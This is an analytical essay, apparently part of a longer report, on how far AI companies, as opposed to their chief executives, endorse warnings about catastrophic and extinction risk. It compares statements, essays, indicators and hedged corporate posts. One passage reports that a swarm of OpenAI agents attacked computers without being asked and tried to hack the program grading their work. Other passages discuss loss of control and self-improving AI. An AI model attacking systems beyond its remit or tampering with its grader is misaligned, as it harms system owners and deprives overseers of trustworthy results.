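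Publicity for the statement blurred the distinction between executives and their companies. An announcement on the online forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, had "Signed by AGI Labs" in its title, though its text named the chief executives. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) In Australia, ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* described "the world's biggest creators of artificial intelligence" as "screaming in unison".

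There is no sign that any of the companies later adopted the statement as its own. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reviewed AI companies' public messages in November 2025 and summer 2026. Both times, it listed the statement under the names of the executives who had signed it and recorded no company as having adopted it.

Internal disagreement is a weak explanation for the lack of a company endorsement, at least at Anthropic. Its chief executive, its president and several other co-founders all signed the statement, so the company could have endorsed it without settling any dispute among them. A simpler explanation is that the organisers collected signatures from individuals and perhaps never asked the companies. Anthropic could still have published the statement under its own name.

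### What the sentence leaves out

The statement gives no probability, so people with very different estimates could sign it. Evan Hubinger, who gave a figure in a 2026 post, signed in 2023 as an Anthropic research scientist. The statement also gives no date, so nothing short of extinction could show whether the signatories were right to worry.

The statement also doesn't specify who should mitigate the risk or how, so OpenAI could have released a more powerful model the next day without contradicting what Altman signed.

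Anyone who signs the statement accepts that AI could cause extinction and that the possibility deserves serious attention from governments. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has called such concerns "complete B.S.", according to the Future of Life Institute, so he could not honestly have signed. But signatories need not think extinction likely, since a government can reasonably spend a lot of money on preventing an improbable disaster. The press release's headline made a stronger claim than the statement, putting the "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", while the signatories had agreed only that both dangers belong among the world's priorities.

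This is an example of Eisenberg's "unified diversity". AI executives, their academic critics and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben could all support the sentence because it did not address their disagreements. Hendrycks told the ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The sentence conveys how bad the worst outcome would be, but not how likely its signatories thought that outcome was.

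Meyer argued that the lack of detail suited the executives, because the sentence made their technology seem powerful while "avoiding any concrete actions that could limit the A.I. leaders' future options". The sentence plainly proposes no concrete actions, but the executives' motives are harder to establish from their signatures. Many professors with no AI products to sell also signed, so people can have reasons to sign other than commercial interest, though that doesn't show why the executives did.

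Other critics objected to the statement's focus on extinction. The computational linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the "real harms" companies were already doing in the name of AI.

### Leaders compared with corporate channels

The Future of Life Institute compares what companies' leaders say about extreme risks with what appears in corporate communications. This table summarises its judgements from November 2025.

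| Company | Leaders | Corporate communications |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warn regularly and without prompting | Warn regularly and without prompting |
| OpenAI | Sometimes discuss extreme risks; Altman has become more optimistic | Sometimes discuss extreme risks |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's leaders discuss them regularly in interviews; Google's do not | Rarely mention them |
| xAI | Musk has warned about them for years | Share no information about them |
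| Meta | Rarely address them, and some have disputed them | Rarely address them |

The gap at Google DeepMind is unusual because the company has two sets of leaders, its own and Google's. Hassabis has compared the risks of AI with climate change and called the possibility of AI systems deceiving people "incredibly dangerous". Sundar Pichai, who runs DeepMind's parent company, Google, told a summit in Paris in 2025, "The biggest risk could be missing out". A post about extinction on a Google website would therefore fit poorly with Pichai's public message. However, James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google and its parent company, Alphabet, signed the 2023 statement.

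At xAI, the warnings come mainly from Musk. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, nine years before xAI existed, and in 2024 gave a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in 2026 he told jurors in his lawsuit against Altman that AI "could kill us all". He made that remark in a formal setting, but as the opponent of a rival company's chief executive. Investors and customers can't tell from any of these remarks what xAI itself accepts.

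Meta's leaders have disputed the risk. Besides LeCun's remark, the company's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, compared the discussion of existential risk to a "moral panic". But Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, thought concern about biological weapons made sense and worried about an untrustworthy government or company controlling very powerful AI, though he described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". Meta's silence about extinction in 2023 was therefore at least consistent with its leaders' statements.

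By summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute saw more emphasis on catastrophic risk at Meta. LeCun had left, and Meta had expanded the catastrophic risks covered in its safety framework, which describes how it manages dangers from advanced models. Its new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had written a paper with Hendrycks and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warning that superintelligence could help "rogue actors" engineer bioweapons. But Wang co-wrote it before joining Meta, so it can't count as Meta's position.

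Altman's warnings have softened. In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us" and urged senators to introduce licences for AI. By 2025 he expected the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable" and told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. These remarks are weak evidence that Altman tells different audiences different things, because they are two years apart and he may have changed his mind.

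Anthropic has the smallest gap between what its leaders say and what the company says, and Amodei sometimes speaks for the company himself. After describing dangers that could threaten "the lives of millions of people", he added, "That is what Anthropic is mostly worried about", in a remark Business Insider published in 2025. He presented the fear as the company's own, which a chief executive normally has the authority to do. The remark does not endorse a claim about extinction, since millions of deaths would leave most of humanity alive.

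The Future of Life Institute reported that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for having the option to slow or pause frontier development, while at Google DeepMind the support came from Hassabis. Each proposal depended on other well-resourced companies in several countries stopping too. This shows that the companies can agree on official positions about grave dangers, at least when those positions require nothing of them until their competitors act.

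A study of large listed companies provides further evidence of caution in official documents. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked 539 documents from 200 companies, including an annual report from each, for acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination by AI systems but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

To pass the test, a company needed only to recognise that a risk existed or was relevant, without giving a probability or describing a response. Saeri and colleagues chose companies by stock-market value in December 2025, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because both were privately owned. The result supports the claim that big listed developers say little about losing control of AI, but it doesn't show how OpenAI and Anthropic compare.

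### How far to trust the indicator

The comparison of leaders and companies comes from "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", one of 37 indicators in the *AI Safety Index*. The institute's staff gather blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements, looking for frequent, specific and prominent discussion of catastrophic outcomes. They also survey the companies, and five of the nine replied for the 2026 edition. Seven outside experts then graded each company on groups of indicators, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades. In summer 2026, Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. Each of these grades covers ten indicators, so it doesn't show how well a company did on extreme-risk transparency alone.

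The indicator's main weakness as evidence of endorsement is that it assesses "companies and their leadership" together, so a company can earn credit for warnings it has never accepted. The entry for OpenAI, for example, lists *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a 2023 post on OpenAI's website, among quotations from Altman. A reader cannot tell from the entry whether the post commits Altman, OpenAI or both.

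The institute also excludes formal safety frameworks from this indicator because it assesses them elsewhere. Companies often discuss catastrophic risk under their own names most fully in these frameworks, so the indicator understates how much they say through corporate channels. The institute doesn't apply the exclusion consistently, since its 2026 entry for Meta cites the company's updated framework as evidence of change.

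Another problem is that the institute's entries don't show how many statements it found or left out when choosing quotations, although it reports using the same search methods for every company. Suppose the chief executive of Tarn, the hypothetical AI developer, mentions extinction in 3 of 50 interviews, and Tarn mentions it in 3 of 1,000 blog posts. A list with three quotations from each would make them look equally outspoken, though the chief executive raises the subject 20 times as often.

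Some entries changed without a stated reason. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Google DeepMind's corporate communications "rarely mention extreme risks". The summer 2026 entry omits that sentence without indicating whether the company had become more open or the institute had changed its mind. The entry for Meta gives a reason for dropping LeCun's remarks, which is that he had left. Source quality also varies. One quotation from Musk links to a website called Pravda, not to a recording or transcript.

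The institute is also an advocate in the debate it is measuring. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and the index separately tracks which companies endorse that statement. Another indicator records whether companies answered the institute's own survey. Signing the 2023 extinction statement counts as evidence of transparency, and six of the seven reviewers signed it, including Krueger, who initiated it.

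This affects what "transparency" means, though it doesn't make the quotations false, and readers can follow the links to check them. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". If he believes that, he is being open about his views, but leaders score well on the indicator only if they acknowledge the danger. A low rating can therefore reflect either secrecy or disagreement with the institute.

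Silence can have other causes too. The institute's entry for the Chinese developer DeepSeek includes a Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to speak to the media without approval. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek's silence would be weak evidence of what its leaders believe.

### A stricter method: ExxonMobil and climate change

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, tested whether the oil company had misled the public. They assembled 187 documents and sorted them by type, rather than choosing revealing quotations. The collection included 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements written like newspaper editorials. All the advertorials had appeared in *The New York Times*.

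The study then classified each document by whether it acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans, doubted this, did both or took no position. Scientists were uncertain in the early years, so the study did not count all doubt against the company. It treated doubt that the climate was warming as reasonable until 1990 and doubt that humans were responsible as reasonable until 1995, the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, first reached each conclusion.

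One author classified every document. To check the results, both authors independently classified a random sample of 36 and agreed on the overall position 89% of the time.

After allowing for reasonable doubt, Supran and Oreskes found that 80% of ExxonMobil's internal documents and 83% of its peer-reviewed papers acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12% of its advertorials did so, and 81% expressed doubt. They wrote that the company had "contributed quietly to climate science and loudly to raising doubts about it" (quoted in Mulvey 2017, *ExxonMobil Attacks New Study That Exposes Its Climate Deception…Again*) and concluded that it had misled the public.

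The internal documents date from 1977 to 1995 and the advertorials from 1989 to 2004, but the same pattern appears when only documents from overlapping years are compared. This is evidence against the explanation that the company might simply have changed its view. A more serious concern is that the study treats Exxon, Mobil and the merged ExxonMobil as one speaker. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, so part of the contrast could be between what one company knew and what the other advertised.

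Researchers could use the same approach for AI. They could collect every public document from a developer over a fixed period, separate executives' interviews from company posts and legal filings, and have two people classify each one independently. The categories would need to distinguish endorsing a claim about extinction from only reporting other people's concerns. Unlike a list of quotations, the results would show how often each channel carries a warning.

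The results would mean something different, though. ExxonMobil's scientists acknowledged the danger in journals that few people read, while the company used advertisements to cast doubt on it before a large audience. At OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, the most alarming statements often come from chief executives speaking in public. A company that leaves extinction out of its blog does not contradict those statements. The public may be unsure whether to treat the warning as the company's own, but the company has not told people that the danger is unproven. Meta comes closer to ExxonMobil's public message because its leaders cast doubt on the risk, but proving deception would require records showing that they privately believed otherwise.

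ExxonMobil's internal documents were essential to the study, and outsiders have no comparable collection from frontier developers. AI also has no equivalent of the panel's conclusions in 1990 and 1995. A researcher could show that Pichai is more reassuring than Hassabis, but without an agreed scientific finding about extinction risk, they could not use the same test to decide which of them is being unreasonable.

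## Essays by chief executives

The executives who signed the 2023 statement agreed to one sentence someone else had drafted. Two of them, Altman and Amodei, have also written about the danger at length on their own websites. Altman wrote *Machine intelligence, part 1* in 2015 and *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025. Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 and the two parts of *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and November 2026. Altman's warnings became milder over time, while Amodei's became more specific and he began using his essays to announce what Anthropic would do.

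| Essay | Voice | Disclaimer near the start | Strongest claim about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine intelligence, part 1* | "I" | None | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | Mostly "we", meaning humanity, the AI industry or OpenAI | None | A small misalignment could do great harm across hundreds of millions of users |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | "I", and once "I and Anthropic" | Its predictions are guesses | Most people underestimate how bad the risks could be |
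| *The Adolescence of Technology* | "I" for fears, "Anthropic's view" for legislation | It does not mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood" | Several traits of AI systems combine into "a recipe for existential danger" |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | "I" for fears, "Anthropic" for a commitment | None | A more capable swarm of misaligned AI agents could have caused catastrophic damage |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | "I" for the argument, "we" for decisions | None | Fully autonomous self-improvement would be dangerous |

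### How Altman's warning changed

Altman wrote *Machine intelligence, part 1* in 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had no AI company to protect. Under one heading, he set out to explain why readers should fear machine intelligence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human, whereas a superhuman AI might. He thought such an AI could wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some other goal that required the resources they live on.

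*The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, does not mention extinction. Altman wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that people would adapt, although whole classes of jobs would disappear. He put solving alignment first in his plan, but his example of misaligned AI was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their long-term wishes. He also worried that one person, company or country might control too much of the technology.

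Altman had once warned of an AI that kills everyone, but his 2025 essay warns of one that serves people badly. Because "alignment" covers both dangers, he never had to retract the earlier warning. But someone who read only the 2025 essay would not learn that he had ranked AI above every other threat to human survival.

In his essays, Altman gave his starkest warning before he had a product and toned it down as OpenAI grew. He may have changed his mind after years in which chatbots caused no disaster, or he may have wanted to keep OpenAI's customers calm. The timing counts against the popular theory that AI executives talk about doom to make their products sound powerful.

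OpenAI did not soften its wording as its chief executive, Sam Altman, did. In 2025, five months after his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, the company gave a graver warning than his on its blog, calling the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic".

Altman's blog is less personal than it looks, because he has also used it to set out OpenAI's product policy. In a 2025 post, he described how an OpenAI app would choose what to show people and promised that the company would help even those who truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry". He has also published under his own name on OpenAI's website, as with *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023).

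Some readers associate even Sam Altman's oldest warnings with OpenAI. The LessWrong post *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces both parts and praises them as unusually clear for "a person at an AGI company", then notes that they predate OpenAI.

### How Amodei's warnings changed

*Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about benefits, such as cures for most diseases. Amodei wrote a few sentences about the risks, which he said were all that stood between humanity and a good future. He also explained that "I and Anthropic" had said so little about benefits until then partly because AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise AI.

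Anthropic later adopted one of the essay's forecasts. Amodei had written that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025, in recommendations to the White House, Anthropic cited the essay and wrote that "we expect" such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. This is an endorsement because the company stated the forecast as its own, and more firmly than Amodei had. A citation alone, like the one OpenAI gave in September 2026 to an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would not have been an endorsement.

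*The Adolescence of Technology* is much darker. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called it a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei asked readers to imagine millions of AI geniuses appearing in a data centre and to consider what a national security official would tell a head of state. He suggested the official might call it the gravest threat "faced in a century, possibly ever" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amodei plainly shares the official's alarm, but he attributed his strongest comparison to an imaginary person, which makes it harder to hold against him, let alone against Anthropic.

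The same essay warns against "doomerism", a term Amodei used partly to mean quasi-religious thinking about AI risks. People who fear extinction could cite the phrase "recipe for existential danger", and people who find such fears hysterical could cite the criticism of doomerism. Eisenberg's account of strategic ambiguity predicts this, but a writer with moderate views would also give both groups something to quote.

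Amodei used the phrase "Anthropic's view has been" when he argued that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, but he wrote "I believe" when discussing the danger itself. Axios, which received the essay before publication, dropped this distinction between the company's view and his own when it subtitled its report, *Behind the Curtain* (2026), "Anthropic's warning to the world".

In September 2026 Amodei wrote about a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with similar flaws "could have caused catastrophic damage". He worried that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked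 computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to follow as AI improved.

That warning is the easiest of Amodei's to check, because he specifies a mechanism, a period and a sum of money. By September 2027, security researchers should be able to judge whether AI systems have gained the ability he described. They could not judge in the same way whether AI poses an "existential danger", and a ruined internet would be far less severe than extinction.

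In his essay, Amodei supported his argument with links to Anthropic's own material. The phrase "losing control of AI systems" links to a page on the company's site, and the essay links to at least seven other company pages and documents. The linked material does not necessarily express the same fear as Amodei.

### What the November essay committed Anthropic to

Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 30 November 2026, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It outlines a possible law on frontier AI and then describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily.

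The most prominent announcement was that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which begins "We recently decided". Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January.

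Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. More than 100 staff were moving to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Under an experimental rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

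The essay contains both Anthropic's commitments and Amodei's personal views. If Amodei had resigned the next morning, the company would still have had a delayed model, reassigned staff and a waiting period, and anyone could have asked whether it was keeping to these measures. It would not have been committed to his conviction that this is the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

The passages on legislation are harder to attribute to either Amodei or Anthropic. Amodei introduced his five principles with "I suggest", but later called Anthropic's actions "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". If "our" refers to the company, Anthropic accepts the principles. A footnote about the White House's talks with China begins "We applaud", which suggests that Amodei was not writing only for himself.

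An essay like this is not entirely personal. It is on Amodei's own website, but he used it to announce these decisions, which he had the authority to do. He could have marked off his own opinions, as Joe Carlsmith did in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), a post about joining the company. Carlsmith wrote, "I'm speaking only for myself and not for Open Phil or Anthropic", even though he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff. In his January disclaimer, Amodei says how confident he is, but not whom he is speaking for.

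News outlets were right to report the decisions as Anthropic's. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) attributed the commitment in the September essay to the company, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) did the same with the training delay. But in January Axios also attributed Amodei's fears to the company, which was a mistake.

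How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland's model suggests that the 14-day rule would matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. But Amodei recommended that the law begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic has adopted less than a quarter of the wait he wants governments to require.

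Outsiders also questioned whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered if Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and reached a natural break. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic could presumably find out too. This makes the announcement more credible, because Anthropic would lose something if it turned out to be false. The commitment is still loose, since Amodei described the company's actions as steps it hopes "to formalize over time".

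### What the 25% figure covers

Amodei's best-known risk estimate comes from interviews. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He did not list the outcomes he meant, but an earlier answer gives some indication. On the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* in 2023, he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at between 10% and 25%. He included failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or nations, conflict between them, and societies being unable to cope.

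Many of those outcomes would leave most people alive, so two people could both answer "25%" and still disagree widely about how likely extinction is.

| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 2% | 20% |
| A permanent worldwide dictatorship | 8% | 2% |
| A war or pandemic that kills hundreds of millions | 15% | 3% |
| Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | 25% |

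All that follows from Amodei's answer is that he puts extinction at no more than 25%. He could think it very unlikely.

Fortune's story about Anthropic's prospectus gave a p(doom) for Amodei that matches the range from the 2023 podcast, but presented it as the chance that humanity ends. On the podcast, he was talking about a catastrophe for civilisation that might come from war or misuse. By 30 November a commenter on StanislavKrym's post was crediting Amodei with a "P(DOOM)" of 15–25% and using it to work out whether it would be rational for Anthropic to stop building AI unilaterally. The answer could be very different if dictatorship and war account for most of the 25%.

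The figure can also be consistent with the November essay, where Amodei wrote of the risks that with the right choices "we can make them very small". Suppose he thinks there is a 40% chance that companies and governments choose well, leaving a 2.5% risk, and a 60% chance that they choose badly, leaving a 40% risk. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 2.5% + 0.6 × 40%, or 25%. An interview answer gives this overall figure, while the essay describes only the better case, so its readers could come away reassured even though Amodei is still seriously worried.

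### Fuller arguments, or warnings without an owner

Essays might be popular with chief executives because they leave room for arguments that would not fit in a company statement. They can also include personal history and literary comparisons that a company would be unlikely to publish under its own name. In the September essay, Amodei wrote about his own early-stage cancer and about his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI policy to two hobbits trying to hurry a talking tree.

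A single author also avoids List and Pettit's discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on related claims can leave a group with inconsistent positions even when each member is consistent. A long essay gives critics specific reasoning to dispute, which the one-sentence statement of 2023 did not. In the comments on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's January essay, one reader objected that he had dismissed as a "hidden assumption" something his opponents had argued for in detail.

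But chief executives have not always used the extra length to argue for their claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz added that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models to set a good example. Lifland had to guess whether Amodei thinks a US-only slowdown would make the risk very small, because Amodei "doesn't explicitly say this".

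Length also does not prevent Anthropic from making the case in its own name. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against goals that include solving "the technical problems of AI safety". The company could also publish a chapter on what happens if those problems stay unsolved.

Critics suspect that essays let Anthropic benefit from a warning without formally endorsing it. Amodei himself described part of this benefit in November, when he wrote that many recruits had joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has spent years studying technology executives' manifestos, pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added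 that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

Amodei's concern about speed may be sincere, and it has outside support. ABC News reported that METR, a non-profit that Anthropic had invited to examine its data and interview its staff, estimated in autumn 2026 that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It is hard to draw conclusions from the 15.9% rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the November essay, because share prices move for many reasons and a delayed product would normally be bad news for investors.

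Karpf's better argument, which does not depend on Amodei's motives, is that banks take their supervisors seriously because governments can punish banks, while a company that invites its own monitors faces no such penalty. Amodei seems to have moved towards this view. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that by November he was warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, and that he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training runs. He also wrote that obeying a new AI law should not protect companies from being sued, and someone who only wanted to look responsible would have little reason to ask for either measure.

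In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Mowshowitz judged that a leaked draft AI bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. One leak is not enough to tell whether Amodei had listened to critics of the draft or whether Anthropic asks for one thing in private while its chief executive asks for another in public, as Farrell and Gibbons' model of two audiences would predict.

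In his essays, Amodei speaks for Anthropic when he discusses a law or a training run, but writes "I" when he discusses the danger to humanity. Anthropic also put its own name to his forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. A shortage of space does not explain the change in voice. Disagreement among Anthropic's staff could explain it just as well as caution about liability, since people who put the odds of disaster at 1% and at 40% can still agree on an action, such as waiting six weeks.

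## Hedged posts in a company's own name

Anthropic and OpenAI have also warned of catastrophe on their own websites, writing as "we". OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, and Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* (2023) in March. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) followed in May, eight days before the extinction statement, and OpenAI returned to the subject in November 2025. In June 2026 the companies published three documents within a week that discussed AI improving itself. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, came first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* appeared two days later, and *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set out OpenAI's plans four days after that.

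Three of the seven documents name no individual author. Executives or staff signed the other four, but they wrote as "we" on a company website, so readers can reasonably treat the text as the company's. Anthropic notes in a footnote to its June post that the quotations from employees are "not official company positions", which implies that the rest of the post is not just personal opinion. Since the text can largely be attributed to the companies, what each company accepted depends on the wording.

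### Four kinds of hedge

| Hedge | Phrase | Source | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | "could be catastrophic" | Anthropic, March 2023 | How likely the catastrophe is |
| Conditional | "if AI progress is rapid" | Anthropic, March 2023 | Whether the condition will hold |
| Attribution | "Some people in the AI field think" | OpenAI, February 2023 | What the company thinks |
| Policy stance | "as potentially catastrophic" | OpenAI, November 2025 | How likely the company thinks the harm is |

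A writer who uses "could" or "conceivable" claims only that something is possible. In May 2023, Altman and two co-founders wrote that it was "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They also wrote, "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive." They took that possibility as settled by writing "given", so OpenAI endorsed the very weak claim that existential risk is possible.

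Some of the strongest claims in these posts are conditional. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if progress is rapid, the risks from AI systems with the wrong goals and from social upheaval "will be very significant". The only hedge in that sentence is the condition, and a few paragraphs earlier Anthropic had written of its picture of rapid progress that "we tend to think it's more likely than not". Together, the two passages imply that Anthropic expected AI to bring very significant risks. Readers have to draw that conclusion themselves, and "very significant" doesn't give them a probability of catastrophe.

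Unusually, OpenAI attributed the reassuring view, that the risks of AGI are fictitious, to "some people". It added that "we would be delighted if they turn out to be right", which implies that they may well be wrong, but it did not say how dangerous it thought AGI was.

### What a policy stance reveals

In a policy stance, a company says how it will act but not how likely it thinks the harm is. OpenAI took one in February 2023, when it wrote that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential".

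Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical AI developer, can pay to prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. If the precaution costs $10 million, it is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.01%, because 0.01% of $100 billion is $10 million. If the precaution costs $10 billion, the chance has to be above 10%. If Tarn takes the $10 million precaution, an outsider can infer only that Tarn thinks the risk is not negligible. Taking the $10 billion precaution would be evidence of real alarm, unless Tarn did it for another reason, such as to please a regulator. Readers therefore learn little from a company's stance until they know what the company has given up because of it.

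In 2023, Anthropic based its stance on three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely sufficient to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a substantial effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic wrote that it should "always act under the assumption" that the pessimistic scenario may be real until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. It gave no odds, so employees with very different estimates could all support the stance.

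Critics can still compare a stance with a company's conduct. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites this passage as a commitment. It also claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and then released models that did. But Anthropic had argued in the same 2023 document that safety research requires frontier models. Because the company never listed what acting on the pessimistic assumption would involve, it could present building such models as consistent with the stance while critics called it a breach.

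OpenAI also did not say what would make it change course. It wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing its models could shift "at some point", and that it would then "significantly change" its plans. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the post to an imaginary ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change "starts to be a real threat".

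OpenAI's stance was weaker by November 2025, when it treated the risks "as potentially catastrophic" rather than as existential. "Catastrophic" is the broader term, and "potentially" adds a second hedge. Operating as if human survival were at stake would justify almost any precaution, but "potentially catastrophic" also describes the risks of a chemical plant. In the same post, OpenAI did write that the whole field might need to consider slowing down.

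### One warning at three strengths

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control" of AI systems. The table paraphrases that warning and then gives two stronger versions, both invented, including their numbers.

| Strength | Sentence | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI. | Almost nothing, since it is false only if self-improvement cannot raise the risk |
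| Medium | We believe recursive self-improvement will make people more likely to lose control of AI. | Whether senior staff agree, whether the company acts accordingly, and whether experiments find that AI-built successors are harder to control |
| Strong | If a model trains its successor without human help before 2029, there is a 20–30% chance that, within a year, a developer will be unable to shut down one of its own systems for at least 24 hours. | Whether a model trains its successor by then and, if so, whether such a failure follows within a year |

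A reader could learn whether the company expects the danger to grow only from the medium and strong versions. The strong version is also much narrower, because a system that nobody can shut down for a day might not hurt anyone. A company makes its claim easier to check by describing a smaller event than the one people fear most.

A single outcome can't refute the strong version either, since events with a 25% chance happen often. A series of forecasts is easier to judge. If Tarn published 20 unrelated forecasts and gave each a 30% chance, about six should come true. If 15 did, readers would have good reason to think Tarn was underestimating the danger.

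### Anthropic's "20XX?" and OpenAI's March 2028

*OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP report in The Star from June 2026, said that Anthropic had called recursive self-improvement plausible but uncertain, while OpenAI "went further" and predicted it by March 2028.

Anthropic wrote that full AI self-improvement was "not inevitable" but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", and it labelled that stage "20XX?" on a timeline. It also described three possible futures. It considered a stall in progress unlikely and thought the world was probably heading for a future in which AI does most of the research while people set its direction. It called the third, full self-improvement, "plausible", a word that different readers will take to mean quite different odds.

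The description of OpenAI overstates what it wrote. Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI, "in tandem with our own researchers". This falls short of AI building its successor with little or no human involvement. March 2028 is also OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, which it described in September 2026 as able to work "under human supervision". The same date has therefore been given for three different events, and AFP reported the most dramatic of them.

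The June forecast is hard to check even though it has a date. Because it uses "may", it would not be false if the date passed and nothing had happened, and "significant fraction" is not defined. Fortune reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Counted in workdays, AI was already doing about three quarters of the work, so the forecast had arguably come true within ten weeks, though an agent's workday may be worth much less than a researcher's.

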